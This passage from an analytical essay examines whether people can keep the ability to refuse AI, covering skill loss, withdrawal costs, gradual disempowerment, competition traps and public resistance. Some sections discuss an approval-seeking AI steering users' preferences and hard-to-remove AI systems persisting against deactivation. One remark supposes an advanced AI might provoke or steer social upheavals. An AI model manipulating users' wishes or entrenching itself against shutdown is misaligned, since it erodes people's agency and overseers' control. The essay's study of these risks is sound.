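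The comparison is most useful for showing how the standard of competence could change. Courts treat conservatorship as a last resort for people who cannot look after themselves. An institution in Krook's future would ask whether the AGI could do better, and every competent adult would fail that test. The Spears case is poor evidence about well-meaning guardians, however. Her supporters alleged that the people in charge of her had forced her to keep a contraceptive device, which is an allegation of mistreatment rather than too much kindness. She also wanted to be free and told a judge so, whereas people who had grown used to a good AGI might never ask for their freedom.

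### How a system that does what people want can narrow their choices

Krook describes people who give their decisions away, but Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that people can lose control of their choices even while they still make them. They object to intent alignment, the standard by which an AI is safe if it does what its users intend. It treats intentions as fixed, but an AI's suggestions help to form them. A system that aims for its users' approval can get it by satisfying their wishes or by steering them towards wishes that are easier to satisfy. Users may not notice this steering, because people tend to feel that an idea is their own even when something else prompted it.

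Mitelut and colleagues illustrate this with a series of small simulations. In the simplest, a person picks at random among four actions. One always gives a reward of 1, another gives 4 a quarter of the time, another gives 10 a tenth of the time, and the last gives 100 one time in a hundred, so each averages 1. An AI observes 10,000 choices and keeps a running estimate of each action's value. Any ranking of the actions is therefore due to chance, but the AI ranked the one that gives 10 highest 31% of the time and the one that gives 100 highest only 18% of the time.

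They then let the person's liking for each action drift at random, as it might under the influence of friends and events. The person still chose all four about equally often. Finally, they added an AI that suggests the action it expects the person to value most and, in doing so, slightly changes how much the person values it. The AI's influence was only 1/200 the size of the random influences, but over 10,000 steps one action crowded out the other three.

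Such a small nudge can outweigh much larger random pushes partly because the random pushes mostly cancel out. 10,000 random pushes of size 1 typically leave a net drift of about 100, the square root of 10,000, while 10,000 nudges of 0.005 that always favour the same action add up to 50. The nudges also reinforce themselves, because a person who likes an action more gives the AI more reason to suggest it again.

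The AI in this simulation is truthful, has no goals of its own and knows exactly what the person values. The person ends up with more reward than before, at least by the values that the AI has helped to raise. The other three actions are still available, but the person has lost the will to choose them. The simulation's weak point is its assumption that the AI's influence never wears off, whereas real people get bored, and some do the opposite of what an app suggests. The simulation makes it plausible that a harmless-looking AI could narrow people's choices, but a toy model cannot establish Mitelut and colleagues' stronger claim that advanced systems will necessarily converge on doing so. They also concede that basic drives such as hunger would be hard for any AI to change.

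Their remedy is to make the AI count agency separately from whatever else it pursues. They define a person's agency *F* as the total value of the worthwhile goals open to that person:

*F* = *f*(*g*₁) + *f*(*g*₂) + … + *f*(*g*ₖ)

Here *f* reflects both how much a goal would contribute to the person's well-being and how able the person is to achieve it. In a plain total, a large gain in one goal would hide the loss of another. So when the AI considers an action, it multiplies the future value of each goal by a weight, which is 1 if the goal has kept its value and a penalty, *ζ*, if it has lost value. It then looks for the action with the best combined score for user approval and weighted agency.

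The formula has a flaw as written, because the penalty multiplies whatever value a goal has left, and a goal that has become impossible presumably has none. If *ζ* is −10, an action that cuts a goal's value from 5 to 1 scores −10, while one that destroys the goal scores 0, so the AI would prefer to destroy it. Penalizing the size of the drop instead would avoid this.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, makes a less technical case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that AI systems built to be highly helpful could *enfeeble* people, leaving them unable to achieve their goals without help, even though the systems would only be following instructions. He points to people who can barely find their way around their own neighbourhood without Google Maps, and to a 2021 survey in which two-thirds of respondents could not spell "separate". The survey is weak evidence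 because it has no figures from before spellcheckers for comparison. Hendrycks also describes how enfeeblement could lead to a loss of control. Automated systems might make the world more complicated while people become less able to deal with it, or events might speed up until people have no time to make decisions themselves.

Hendrycks also describes a selection process that requires no bad intentions. People will switch off programs that are easy to remove more often than programs built into their daily work, so over time the programs still running will tend to be the hardest to give up. He expects something similar with AI companions, because people who depend on one for company will resist deactivating it even if it becomes dangerous in other ways.

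### When people come to prefer dependence

In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) describe each use of AI as an exchange in which the user gets an answer and gives up a little practice. Users notice the answer but not the loss of practice, which builds up over years. Beyond a point that Margondai and colleagues call the surrender threshold, working unaided becomes hard enough that people avoid it. In the most advanced cases, known in the paper as *preference inversion*, people experience their dependence as something they prefer. Unlike people who resent depending on a system, they no longer look for a way out.

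For Margondai and colleagues, preference inversion requires that a person prefers to go on delegating, can no longer do the task unaided to the required standard, and discounts or denies the loss. An accountant who uses software but could still do the books by hand is delegating sensibly. So is one who knows that she has forgotten how and thinks the time saved was worth it. An accountant who has forgotten how, insists that she still could, and wants to keep the software meets all three conditions. An off switch or a warning label would not give her anything she wants, which is why Margondai and colleagues think that restoring people's autonomy would by then have become a cultural and political problem.

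A researcher could test for denial by asking the accountant to predict how well she would do a task unaided and then having her do it. Discounting is much harder to establish. Someone who says that she has lost a skill and hardly minds may be fooling herself, or she may care less about the skill than the researcher does. Without a way to tell these apart, anyone who disapproves of a technology could dismiss its satisfied users as cases of preference inversion.

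Some dependent users also notice what is happening to them. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults perceive dependence on AI, one dependent participant admitted turning to chatbots "too quickly" despite knowing that doing the work unaided would probably be better. Another described "skills [being] less exercised". These self-reports do not measure skill, but they suggest that people can recognize their dependence and still be stuck in it. In Frankfurt's terms, the first user wants to want to do the work, but that second-order desire has not changed the habit. People can therefore lose much of their ability to refuse AI well before they reach preference inversion, and some may never reach it.

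Margondai and colleagues accept the long-established finding that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, and they do not claim that lost skills are gone for good. But relearning takes time, and a pilot or doctor who suddenly has to work alone may not have any. They also say that someone can stop passively accepting answers and start thinking again within hours, but that a skill that has faded over years takes sustained practice to rebuild. A doctor who switches off the AI for an afternoon might feel in charge again but still misread a scan.

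### A worked example of rising withdrawal cost

Some invented numbers illustrate how all this affects refusal. Suppose that when the clinic adopts its scan-reading program, a year's work is worth 70 points without the program and 90 with it. By withdrawing, the clinic would lose 20 points a year. If the program turned out to have a defect that took away 30 points a year, the clinic should drop it.

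Years later, the program has improved and the doctors have lost practice.

| | At adoption | After years of use |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year's work with the program | 90 | 95 |
| Value of a year's work without it | 70 | 50 |
| Withdrawal cost | 20 | 45 |
| Value with the program and a 30-point defect | 60 | 65 |

The same defect no longer justifies refusing the program. The clinic now produces 65 points of value with the faulty program and only 50 without it, so the managers would be right to keep it, even though the clinic once produced 70 without any program.

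Most of the change comes from the doctors' loss of skill. If the program had improved to 95 while their unaided work stayed at 70, the clinic would lose 25 points by withdrawing and should still drop the faulty program. If the program had never improved but their skills had faded to 50, the clinic would lose 40 points by withdrawing and should keep it. An organisation that tracks only its AI's improvement will therefore miss most of the decline in its ability to refuse.

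Even accepting every figure in the table, a defender of the program could fairly say that, with a defect of 30, adopting it was still a good decision. If the clinic gained at least 20 points a year for ten years before the defect appeared, it would take at least forty years at 5 points a year below its old unaided standard to cancel that gain. But the more the clinic would lose by withdrawing, the more bad treatment it has to put up with. At adoption, the supplier could raise the price or neglect the product until the clinic lost just under 20 points, and the clinic would still do better to stay. Later, the supplier could impose a loss of nearly 45 points before the clinic did better to leave.

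The clinic might also be able to give up the faulty program by retraining its doctors. Suppose retraining takes two years, during which the clinic's work is worth 50 points a year instead of 65, and that its value then returns to 70. The clinic loses 30 points during the retraining and gains 5 a year afterwards, so it breaks even six years after the retraining ends. Patient managers with money in reserve could do this, but managers who had to balance the books every year would probably keep the faulty program.

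### Why calculators and maps did not end human judgement

Much of this argument can be tested. It requires that AI outperform people at things they care about, that people respond by delegating more, and that their unused skills fade faster than they restore them. Experimental evidence already supports a loss of skill. Chin and colleagues cite trials in which people who had used an AI assistant solved 57% of fraction problems once they no longer had it, compared with 73% for people who had never had one. But the claim that lost autonomy outweighs any reward is a value judgement that no experiment could settle.

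The most familiar objection is that people have made similar warnings about earlier technologies. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later generations worried about printing, calculators and search engines. Margondai and colleagues agree that none of these caused human ability to collapse, though they offer no historical data. Chin and colleagues suggest that some delegation does no harm because the tool is reliable and the displaced skill matters only in limited situations. Calculators meet both conditions, and their users still have to decide what to calculate and notice when a result, such as a grocery bill of £4,000, must be wrong.

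A driver who gets lost without her map app has lost some of her ability to refuse it, though she still decides where to go and can tell when she has arrived at the wrong place. Modern countries couldn't give up writing either, and hardly anyone regrets that. Earlier tools did wear away people's ability to do without them, and the result was mostly fine. Since dependence by itself cannot be the harm, anyone who expects AI to turn out worse has to explain what is different about it.

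Margondai and colleagues name three differences between AI and earlier tools. Writing took over memory and calculators took over arithmetic, while AI can take over judgement. Many AI companies design their products to keep people engaged, whereas calculator makers did not try to maximise the time people spent calculating. And unlike a book, an AI that remembers its users builds up a better model of them as they practise less.

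The difference in scope seems the most important, because people used their own judgement to catch the mistakes of earlier tools. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that people who let AI handle their finances, careers and relationships may lose the ability to recognise when its advice is inappropriate. The other two differences apply only to some products. A company that licenses scan-reading software by the year gains nothing from longer sessions, though it gains from customers who cannot leave. Margondai and colleagues acknowledge that a system that retains nothing about its users does not build up a model of them, but they expect most commercial products to have memory.

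AI also differs from calculators in who controls it. A supplier can change its AI product overnight, which nobody can do to the rules of arithmetic, and users who have stopped checking its answers may not notice. On Pettit's account of domination, this makes depending on an AI more like depending on an employer than on the alphabet.

How much warning people would get depends on how their skills decline. Ordinary theories of forgetting predict that unaided performance will fall gradually as people delegate more. Margondai and colleagues predict that it will hold up fairly well and then drop sharply, and they say that a steady decline would prove their surrender threshold wrong. Nobody has yet run the test they propose, which would follow people with and without AI assistance over a long period and regularly make them work alone. Researchers would have to look at each person's results separately,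 because if people reached their thresholds at different times, the average could fall smoothly even though each person's performance had dropped suddenly. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) called for agreed measures of abilities such as attention span, numeracy and working memory, so that people would notice a widespread decline.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) also describes a sharp threshold, but in a mathematical model rather than in observations of people. In that model, human skill collapses once the AI's capability passes a critical level, and recovery is then extremely slow. Occasional AI failures help to preserve skill because people have to step in. If real users behave the same way, a very reliable AI's rare failures will come when its users are most out of practice.

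The same model suggests that people would keep most of their ability if they did 20% of their tasks without AI. For the clinic in the worked example, this would reduce the value of a year's work from 90 points to 86 at first, and from 95 to 90 once the program had improved. If working without AI kept the doctors' unaided work at 70, the clinic would still be better off dropping the program over a 30-point defect. Four or five points a year is a modest loss for keeping that option, though a clinic whose rivals use AI for every scan may find it hard to accept.

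## The view that competition removes the option to refuse

A clinic that pays to keep its doctors practised at reading scans has to compete with clinics that use AI for every scan, which can charge less and give patients their results the same afternoon. The careful clinic may lose so many patients that it can no longer afford this precaution. Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and four co-authors argued in 2025 that similar pressure could act on whole societies. They called the outcome "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their work, even if no machine seizes power and nobody intends the result.

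### What institutions have needed people for

Kulveit and colleagues argue that markets and governments serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these institutions on purpose, by voting, suing or shopping elsewhere, and the institutions cannot function without people. A factory that treats its staff badly enough loses them, and a government that ruins its taxpayers runs short of money. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. They expect both kinds to weaken once AI can do the work, since a vote or a boycott is more effective when the people behind it could also stop working.

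In the economy, people would mainly lose their leverage as workers. Workers can strike or resign, and they influence what firms produce by spending their wages. If AI does the same jobs for less, strikes would no longer halt production, and firms would have no reason to please people without wages unless those people had some other income. Firms might still prosper by selling to one another. They could build data centres where they used to build houses, and both sides could profit from every sale.

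People have leverage over culture because they write the songs and sermons, pass them on and choose among them. A way of life that left its followers unable to feed themselves also tended to die out with them. If AI produces most of what people read and does the work that keeps them fed, that constraint weakens, and a belief can spread widely even though the people who hold it do badly. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rejects much of Kulveit and colleagues' argument but accepts this part.

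Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, compares the coming situation with AI to that of rentier states, which earn most of their income from oil and so depend less on their citizens' labour. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where rulers have spent much of the oil money on subsidies and public jobs. The comparison is more relevant to refusal once this is corrected, because a Saudi citizen may live comfortably and still have little say over how much the state provides or whether it continues. Pettit describes this condition as latitude without liberty. Norway, by contrast, was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and its voters have kept control of the money. This supports *Position*'s argument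 that governments should tax AI early, while they still depend on their citizens.

A state also needs people to carry out its orders, and sometimes they won't. Officers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and clerks may leak a document. An automated police force would remove that limit on what a government can do.

People usually repair one of these systems with another. Voters restrain firms through the state, and newspapers and campaigners restrain the state. Kulveit and colleagues worry that these systems would all stop serving people at around the same time, because a loss in one makes the others harder to defend. Workers who lose their wages stop paying union dues and newspaper subscriptions, so fewer people investigate the companies that replaced those workers. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies has more reason to listen to them about regulation, and their products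 supply much of what voters read about whether regulation is needed.

A government might lose the ability to oppose AI even if its voters still wanted to. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes one way this could happen, a "capacity cascade". AI systems that compete for attention keep visible emergencies in front of officials, who move their analysts from long-term work to the latest crisis. Experts who could forecast slow-building dangers leave because they can't finish their work. With fewer experts, the government delegates more decisions to AI, so the remaining experts get less practice, and eventually no one in the government can tell whether an AI's recommendation is bad.

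This adds to Kulveit and colleagues' account by explaining how officials could lose their judgement while citizens still have their votes. The mechanism is plausible, but Sahoo's evidence for it is poor. In his test on US federal budgets, he classes $150 billion of 2007 spending as preventive and says this was about 86% of all federal spending, when it was closer to 5%. His forecasts of when the loss becomes irreversible come from a simple model, and readers should not rely on them.

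### Why obedient AI would not prevent it

Much AI safety research aims to make each system do what its operator wants. Even if this research succeeded completely, firms would still compete, each with an AI that faithfully pursued its interests. A firm that told its AI to keep people involved at some cost in profit would lose business to firms that gave no such instruction.

One of Kulveit's co-authors compares people in this position to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely plead their case, but the monkeys produce little the city wants. Companies and the government keep bidding for the land, and the representatives become a small, weak interest group. Eventually even the monkeys who own index funds have to sell the forest, and then go broke paying rent. The same co-author asks whether several small states could end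 an arms race if each had a brilliant and loyal AI diplomat. They might, or the diplomats might find cleverer ways to threaten one another. He is not certain, but thinks the answer depends on whether cooperation problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes more intelligent together.

In a comment on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit adds that it matters whom a government's AI obeys. If it serves the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes, with nobody in particular in charge. If it serves the president personally, the country has moved from a republic towards a dictatorship. He concedes that a much stronger kind of alignment, in which the AI did what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, would avoid the problem. Firms and governments would still have to choose such a system over one that put their own interests first.

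### How dependence reinforces itself

In the previous section's example, withdrawing became harder for the clinic mostly because its doctors lost their skill. Competition can make withdrawing harder even for an organisation that has kept all its skills. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security co-written by a former head of Google, describes how this might happen.

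Companies first use AI systems for emails and paperwork. This saves time, so competitors have to adopt them too, and business speeds up. People can then no longer follow what is going on without AI, so managers hand over whole projects, then departments, then supply chains. Each handover makes the next more necessary, because competitors' systems have made the work faster and more complicated. Once essential services run this way, switching the systems off would be like switching off the power grid, and people would have lost the skills to take over.

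Hendrycks and colleagues make the same argument about armies. A government that removed AI from its forces would leave them weaker than a rival's, so it keeps the AI even if it would prefer that neither side had any. Minsky gave much the same answer in 1970 when Darrach asked why people could not just unplug a dangerous machine. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a country gets into that position through many small decisions that each save time or money.

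Keeping its doctors in practice may therefore not be enough for the careful clinic. If insurers come to expect a report within the hour because every other clinic delivers one, a doctor who reads scans as well as she did ten years ago will be too slow to serve as a fallback.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer this as a scenario and do not measure how fast such a loop runs. The loop also depends on AI decisions being better than human ones, or at least cheap and fast enough to win business. Where they are not, a firm that holds back on AI may do better than rivals that rush to adopt it, which would slow the loop.

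### Two firms that would both rather decline

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) analyses a trap of this kind with an economic model. In a simple example with invented numbers, two grocery firms share a market equally. Each pays its workers 10 a year, and the workers spend all of it on the two firms' goods. Outside customers spend another 20. Total sales are therefore 40, so each firm takes in 20, pays 10 in wages and keeps 10. An AI system then becomes available that can do all of one firm's work for 4.

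If one firm adopts the system, the workers it lays off stop spending their 10, and each firm's sales fall by 5. The adopter takes in 15, pays 4 and keeps 11. Its rival also takes in 15 but still pays 10 in wages, so it keeps 5. If both adopt, total sales fall to 20, and each firm takes in 10, pays 4 and keeps 6.

| | Second firm declines | Second firm adopts |
|---|---|---|
| First firm declines | 10 each | First keeps 5, second keeps 11 |
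| First firm adopts | First keeps 11, second keeps 5 | 6 each |

Each firm keeps 1 more by adopting, whatever the other firm does. So both adopt, and both end up with 6 when they could have had 10. This happens because a firm that adopts gets the whole saving in wages, while half of the lost sales fall on its rival. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Both managers adopt even though they can read the table and see the result. A promise to hold back wouldn't help, since each firm would gain by breaking it.

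In this example a firm can still refuse, because refusing costs it only 1. But the market still shrinks when its rival adopts the system, and most of the benefit of refusing goes to that rival, which keeps 11 instead of 6. Refusing costs more when there are more competitors. If ten such firms shared a market of the same size per firm and nine adopted the system, the tenth would keep 1 by refusing and 6 by adopting it too. A firm with no rivals would refuse, because it would lose 10 in sales to save 6 in wages.

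Collective opposition changes the payoffs. A rule that stopped both grocers from adopting would raise each firm's profit from 6 to 10. A tax of 5 on each firm that adopted would have the same effect, because adopting would then leave a firm 4 worse off whatever its rival did. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine six policies and find that only a tax of this sort fully removes the incentive to automate too much. Neither a tax on profits nor a basic income paid to everyone changes the decision. A manager could therefore use the system every day while sincerely campaigning for a law against it, so her use of it would not mean she approved of it.

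Firms in the model choose only once, but real grocers compete every year, so they could escape the trap if each held off on automating for as long as the other did. A firm that broke this understanding would gain 1 in the first year and lose 4 in every later year, so patient managers might keep to it. They would find this harder if firms could hide what they had automated or if new firms kept entering the market, and a competition authority might treat their agreement as a cartel.

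The trap also depends on what happens to the laid-off workers. If they quickly replaced half their income elsewhere and spent it as before, both firms would keep 11 by adopting, and neither would regret it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. They also cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive predicted that most companies would soon reach the same conclusion. One company's announcement is weak evidence about how many laid-off workers will find new jobs.

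The grocers can see their loss in their accounts, which gives them a reason to support a tax. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a loss that may never appear in a firm's accounts. In the version where both firms keep 11, the workers may still have lost their power to strike, and the town may have lost the people who used to pay for its newspaper. Neither firm would gain from joining a campaign to reverse these losses, so opposition would have to come from people who had already lost some of the means to organise it.

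### Whether owners, voters and regulators would keep their leverage

Economists reply that people do not need wages to have power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes this argument in the most detail. If machines do all the work, the income goes to the people who own the machines, and they could have AI invest their money for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between cheap copies might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. People with money would still decide which films and opinions found a market. A few dozen people lead the most powerful governments and AI companies, and the essay questions why they would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves, especially with truthful AI advisers to warn them.

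The economist Tyler Cowen argues similarly in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025). He expects many cheap AI systems, with many human owners and plenty of checks and balances. He points out that an individual has never had any bargaining power against a society united against him, but that societies hardly ever unite in that way. He sees no reason to think that AI systems will collude against people, least of all American and Chinese ones. This would be a good answer to someone who feared a conspiracy. But the two grocers in the table got into trouble because they could not collude, and rivalry between American and Chinese systems could do the same damage.

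Kulveit replies to the essay that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A shareholder needs courts and police to collect what is hers, and people who live on redistributed taxes need the government to keep paying, even though Britons and Americans think of property rights as solid. The essay's author asks why this would be any different from today, when wages also depend on the law. The difference seems to be that if a government stopped protecting wages, people could stop working, and the government would soon feel the effects. A shareholder whose machines run without her can't put that pressure on the government.

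Kulveit also distinguishes nominal power from real power. Officials have collected British customs duties in the monarch's name for centuries. Medieval kings could spend the money, but the present king has no say in how it is spent. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud gives another example, the landed aristocracy, who had land and political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Owners of today's assets might miss out on AI's wealth in the same way. One commenter on the essay noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

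The example of the kings supports Kulveit's view less than it first appears to. Another commenter points out that English kings did not lose power gradually and without noticing. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II lost his throne in a revolution. If today's owners and rulers resisted as hard, the result would look more like an open struggle. Those kings also lost power to other people, and most of their subjects gained from it.

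Kulveit argues that customers' money matters less than it seems, because culture shapes what customers want. He says, for example, that anonymous accounts run by people with hardly any money can influence Elon Musk's opinions. The essay's author answers that people will own the AI systems that produce culture. A commenter adds that engaging material will be so cheap to make that even a small, poorly funded group could compete for attention. Nobody yet has evidence that would settle the disagreement.

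Kulveit's reply works well against the claim that most people would keep their leverage. Most people own few shares, and the essay says that only a small fraction of humanity would have significant income from capital. Its author expects an extreme concentration of power and objects mainly to the claim that everyone would lose it. He guesses that everyone losing power after alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Kulveit's reply is much weaker against this narrower position, because a small group with good information and a strong interest in staying in charge should be able to coordinate better than millions of firms. But whether a few owners keep power or everyone loses it, an ordinary person who wants to refuse an AI system depends on decisions she can't influence.

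The essay suggests that a government could spread ownership by taxing AI, giving everyone a share of the proceeds, requiring them to invest it and letting them spend only the interest. People would then no longer depend on a new act of generosity each year. They would still depend on the courts, but if everyone owned shares, they would have a common interest in defending them.

Voters might also keep more power than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Politicians court pensioners because they vote in large numbers, which is evidence that people can have political power without working. But pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials who have elderly parents and would object if the government stopped counting old people's votes. No democracy has yet governed a population whose work it did not need at all, so it is unknown whether one would still respect that population's votes.

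Regulators keep the most leverage where one authority covers every competitor. Aviation authorities still require every airline to put two pilots in the cockpit of a large passenger jet, so no airline loses business by doing so. A medical regulator could protect the careful clinic with a similar rule, if it still employed people who understood the value of reading scans unaided. No authority has power over both the United States and China, so each would have to trust the other or find a way to check on it. Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on AI's influence, among other remedies, while some of their critics expect people to notice the loss and resist in time.

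## The view that people will notice and resist

Some critics of these forecasts think people are unlikely to lose so much influence without resisting. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that people will see large changes coming, quarrel over them and organise, and that these conflicts may change the course of AI before anyone loses control of it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are also optimistic, but because they expect organisations to adopt AI slowly enough for people to stay in charge.

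### Jedlička's case against a smooth decline

Jedlička examines Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of how lesser harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption could pile up until society collapses. He praises both for considering politics, culture and the economy, but thinks they still treat technology as the force that drives everything else. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

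Jedlička also objects that the two accounts contain only positive feedback, where a change speeds itself up. For example, when experts leave a government that relies on AI, it has to rely on AI even more. He finds no negative feedback, where a change sets off something that slows it, as when complaints about a product lead a regulator to restrict it. He grants that the accounts discuss what governments could do, but says they pay little attention to people organising against AI. He reads Kulveit and colleagues as assuming that AI-equipped security forces would hold off any revolution. He makes a similar complaint about Krook's account, in which people hand over their decisions without ever challenging the systems that receive them.

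The criticism is strongest where AI visibly hurts people. When a system keeps working well, like the clinic's program, people have little to organise against.

### How resistance could start

Jedlička thinks people can resist AI before it harms them, because they act on what they believe about a situation, whether or not they are right. If enough customers believe a bank is failing, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, a public that blames AI for layoffs may turn against it even if the real cause was bad management. He uses *social singularity* for the point at which people's responses to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect its development. The name plays on "technological singularity", a hypothetical threshold beyond which AI progress would transform the world. If fear of that threshold led governments to restrict AI, the prediction that AI will cross it would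 defeat itself.

People who act on a forecast can restrict a system while it is still easy to stop using it. This is a good answer to the worry that people will notice a problem only after they have lost the skills to deal with it. But experience also shapes what people expect, and a clinic that has had ten good years with a program will probably expect the next year to be good too.

Beliefs change policy only when people organise around them. Jedlička imagines two camps. "AI-loyalists" would include employees of AI companies and their suppliers, whose income depends on the industry's growth. "Anti-AI radicals" would come from those who had lost jobs or independence to AI. He notes that many workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation. He also points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines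 in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. These episodes are good evidence that people resist disruptive technology, but they give little reason to think resistance succeeds. Jedlička himself says their direct impact was often short-lived, and textile mills kept their machines.

Nobody can predict such revolts well. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose 1978 work Jedlička cites, explained why with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. One person will riot whatever the others do, one will join after a single person has started, one after two have, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. If someone who needs two companions replaces the person who needs one, the first rioter acts alone and nobody joins. The two crowds are almost identical, so they would be hard to tell apart with a survey beforehand. A hidden majority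 against AI could therefore emerge suddenly. But everyone in Granovetter's crowd would riot if enough others did, whereas people who are content with a system may have no grievance for other people's resistance to bring out.

Opposition might also succeed in some countries and fail in others. Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI will be rolled out in much the same way everywhere, when the European Union has strict AI laws and strong protection for workers, China's Communist Party can control both deployment and public debate, and the United States has relied largely on voluntary measures. These differences could preserve the ability to refuse. If one country's doctors kept reading scans without AI, for example, they could later retrain doctors elsewhere. But Jedlička expects Europe's social protections to soften the effects of job losses and so reduce conflict.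 People who lose their work but keep a decent income may have less reason to organise.

Psychological mechanisms can also either encourage or discourage resistance. According to reactance theory, people who feel that a freedom they value is under threat want to win it back. An employer who orders staff to use an AI assistant may well provoke this reaction. One who merely offers it probably won't, even if the staff end up equally dependent, because nobody has taken a freedom from them. Attachment can make people less likely to resist. Jedlička describes a study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. He expects some people to rebel against AI carers and others to prefer them to human company. Attached users can also campaign to keep a system. *Please, don't kill the only model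 that still feels human* (2026) examines the #Keep4o protests, in which some users did this.

Lock-in, when an early choice becomes hard to reverse, may also help the AI-loyalists. Jedlička gives the example of railway track width, which Britain set by law in 1846. Once companies had laid track and built trains to fit, changing the width would have meant replacing both. A hospital that designs its staffing and records around AI would have similar trouble removing it. But lock-in can also preserve early safeguards. A rule that doctors must read some scans unaided would be much easier to keep if hospitals had planned their rotas around it from the start.

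Jedlička does not claim that resistance will succeed, and he says his mechanisms are not a predictive model. He says a decline could continue for a long time before a sudden revolt, and a government that crushed the revolt might become stronger. He adds that a sufficiently advanced AI might foresee such upheavals, and might even cause them or steer societies towards them. His paper makes a decline without conflict look unlikely, but people can fight hard over a technology and still lose the ability to refuse it.

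### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but never became anything like a separate species. Narayanan (2026) restated the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers that July. He divides the spread of AI into four stages: researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn to work with them, and organisations rearrange themselves around them. He says the last stage takes decades and has not really begun, even among software engineers.

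His main example is the electric factory. Steam-powered factories had one large engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first tried replacing that engine with an electric generator, which did not work. They took about 40 years to learn to put power wherever they needed it, lay out the building around an assembly line, and train and hire workers differently. AI adoption is uneven in a similar way. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #193* that Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, said in autumn 2026 that he still came across some of America's 100 largest companies using no coding agents.

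Slow adoption gives people time to object. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so individuals, organisations and governments can intervene at many points. They also think people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, and that doing so doesn't seem particularly hard. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply from 2026, treats technical progress on alignment as urgent.

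Narayanan expects knowledge workers to become more like crane operators, who let a machine do the lifting but remain in control of it. In software, AI has sped up writing and debugging code, which he estimates is perhaps a third of the work. People still decide what to build and have to understand the result well enough to take responsibility for it. AI agents are also less dependable than their test scores suggest. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes giving consistent results and recognising mistakes the model itself has made. People therefore have a practical reason to keep checking AI's work for now, but this protection will weaken as reliability improves.

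None of this guarantees that people will be able to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a slow process, and Narayanan's fourth stage is when an organisation is most likely to lose its fallback. A factory owner who had only swapped engines could have gone back to steam, but one who had rebuilt the whole plant around electric motors could not. A crane operator controls the crane but cannot lift the load without it, so a whole profession could keep control in Narayanan's sense and still lose the ability to refuse. Narayanan also points out that radiologists have embraced AI and that their numbers have grown, despite Hinton's prediction a decade ago that they would soon be practically extinct. This growth is reassuring about their jobs, but it doesn't show whether they could work without AI, which would have to be tested directly.

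Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", so their statement that people should stay in control is not evidence that people will. They also acknowledge that governments make poor use of the opportunities that slow adoption gives them. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, but call the US government's record on this underwhelming. They add that criminals can misuse a new AI system without waiting for institutions to adopt it.

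Narayanan allows one exception to his framework, a sudden break such as AI that rapidly improves itself. He doubts that this would transform society overnight, since medical trials, for example, would still take years. Such a break has become less remote. In autumn 2026 Anthropic warned prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI.

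### Organised opposition in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 protesters went on hunger strike to stop companies from developing the most advanced AI, but the companies continued. In 2026 opposition reached Congress and the companies themselves. Benjamin Guggenheim reported in *AI & Tech Brief* on 14 July 2026 that a moratorium on data centres was becoming a mainstream demand among House Democrats.

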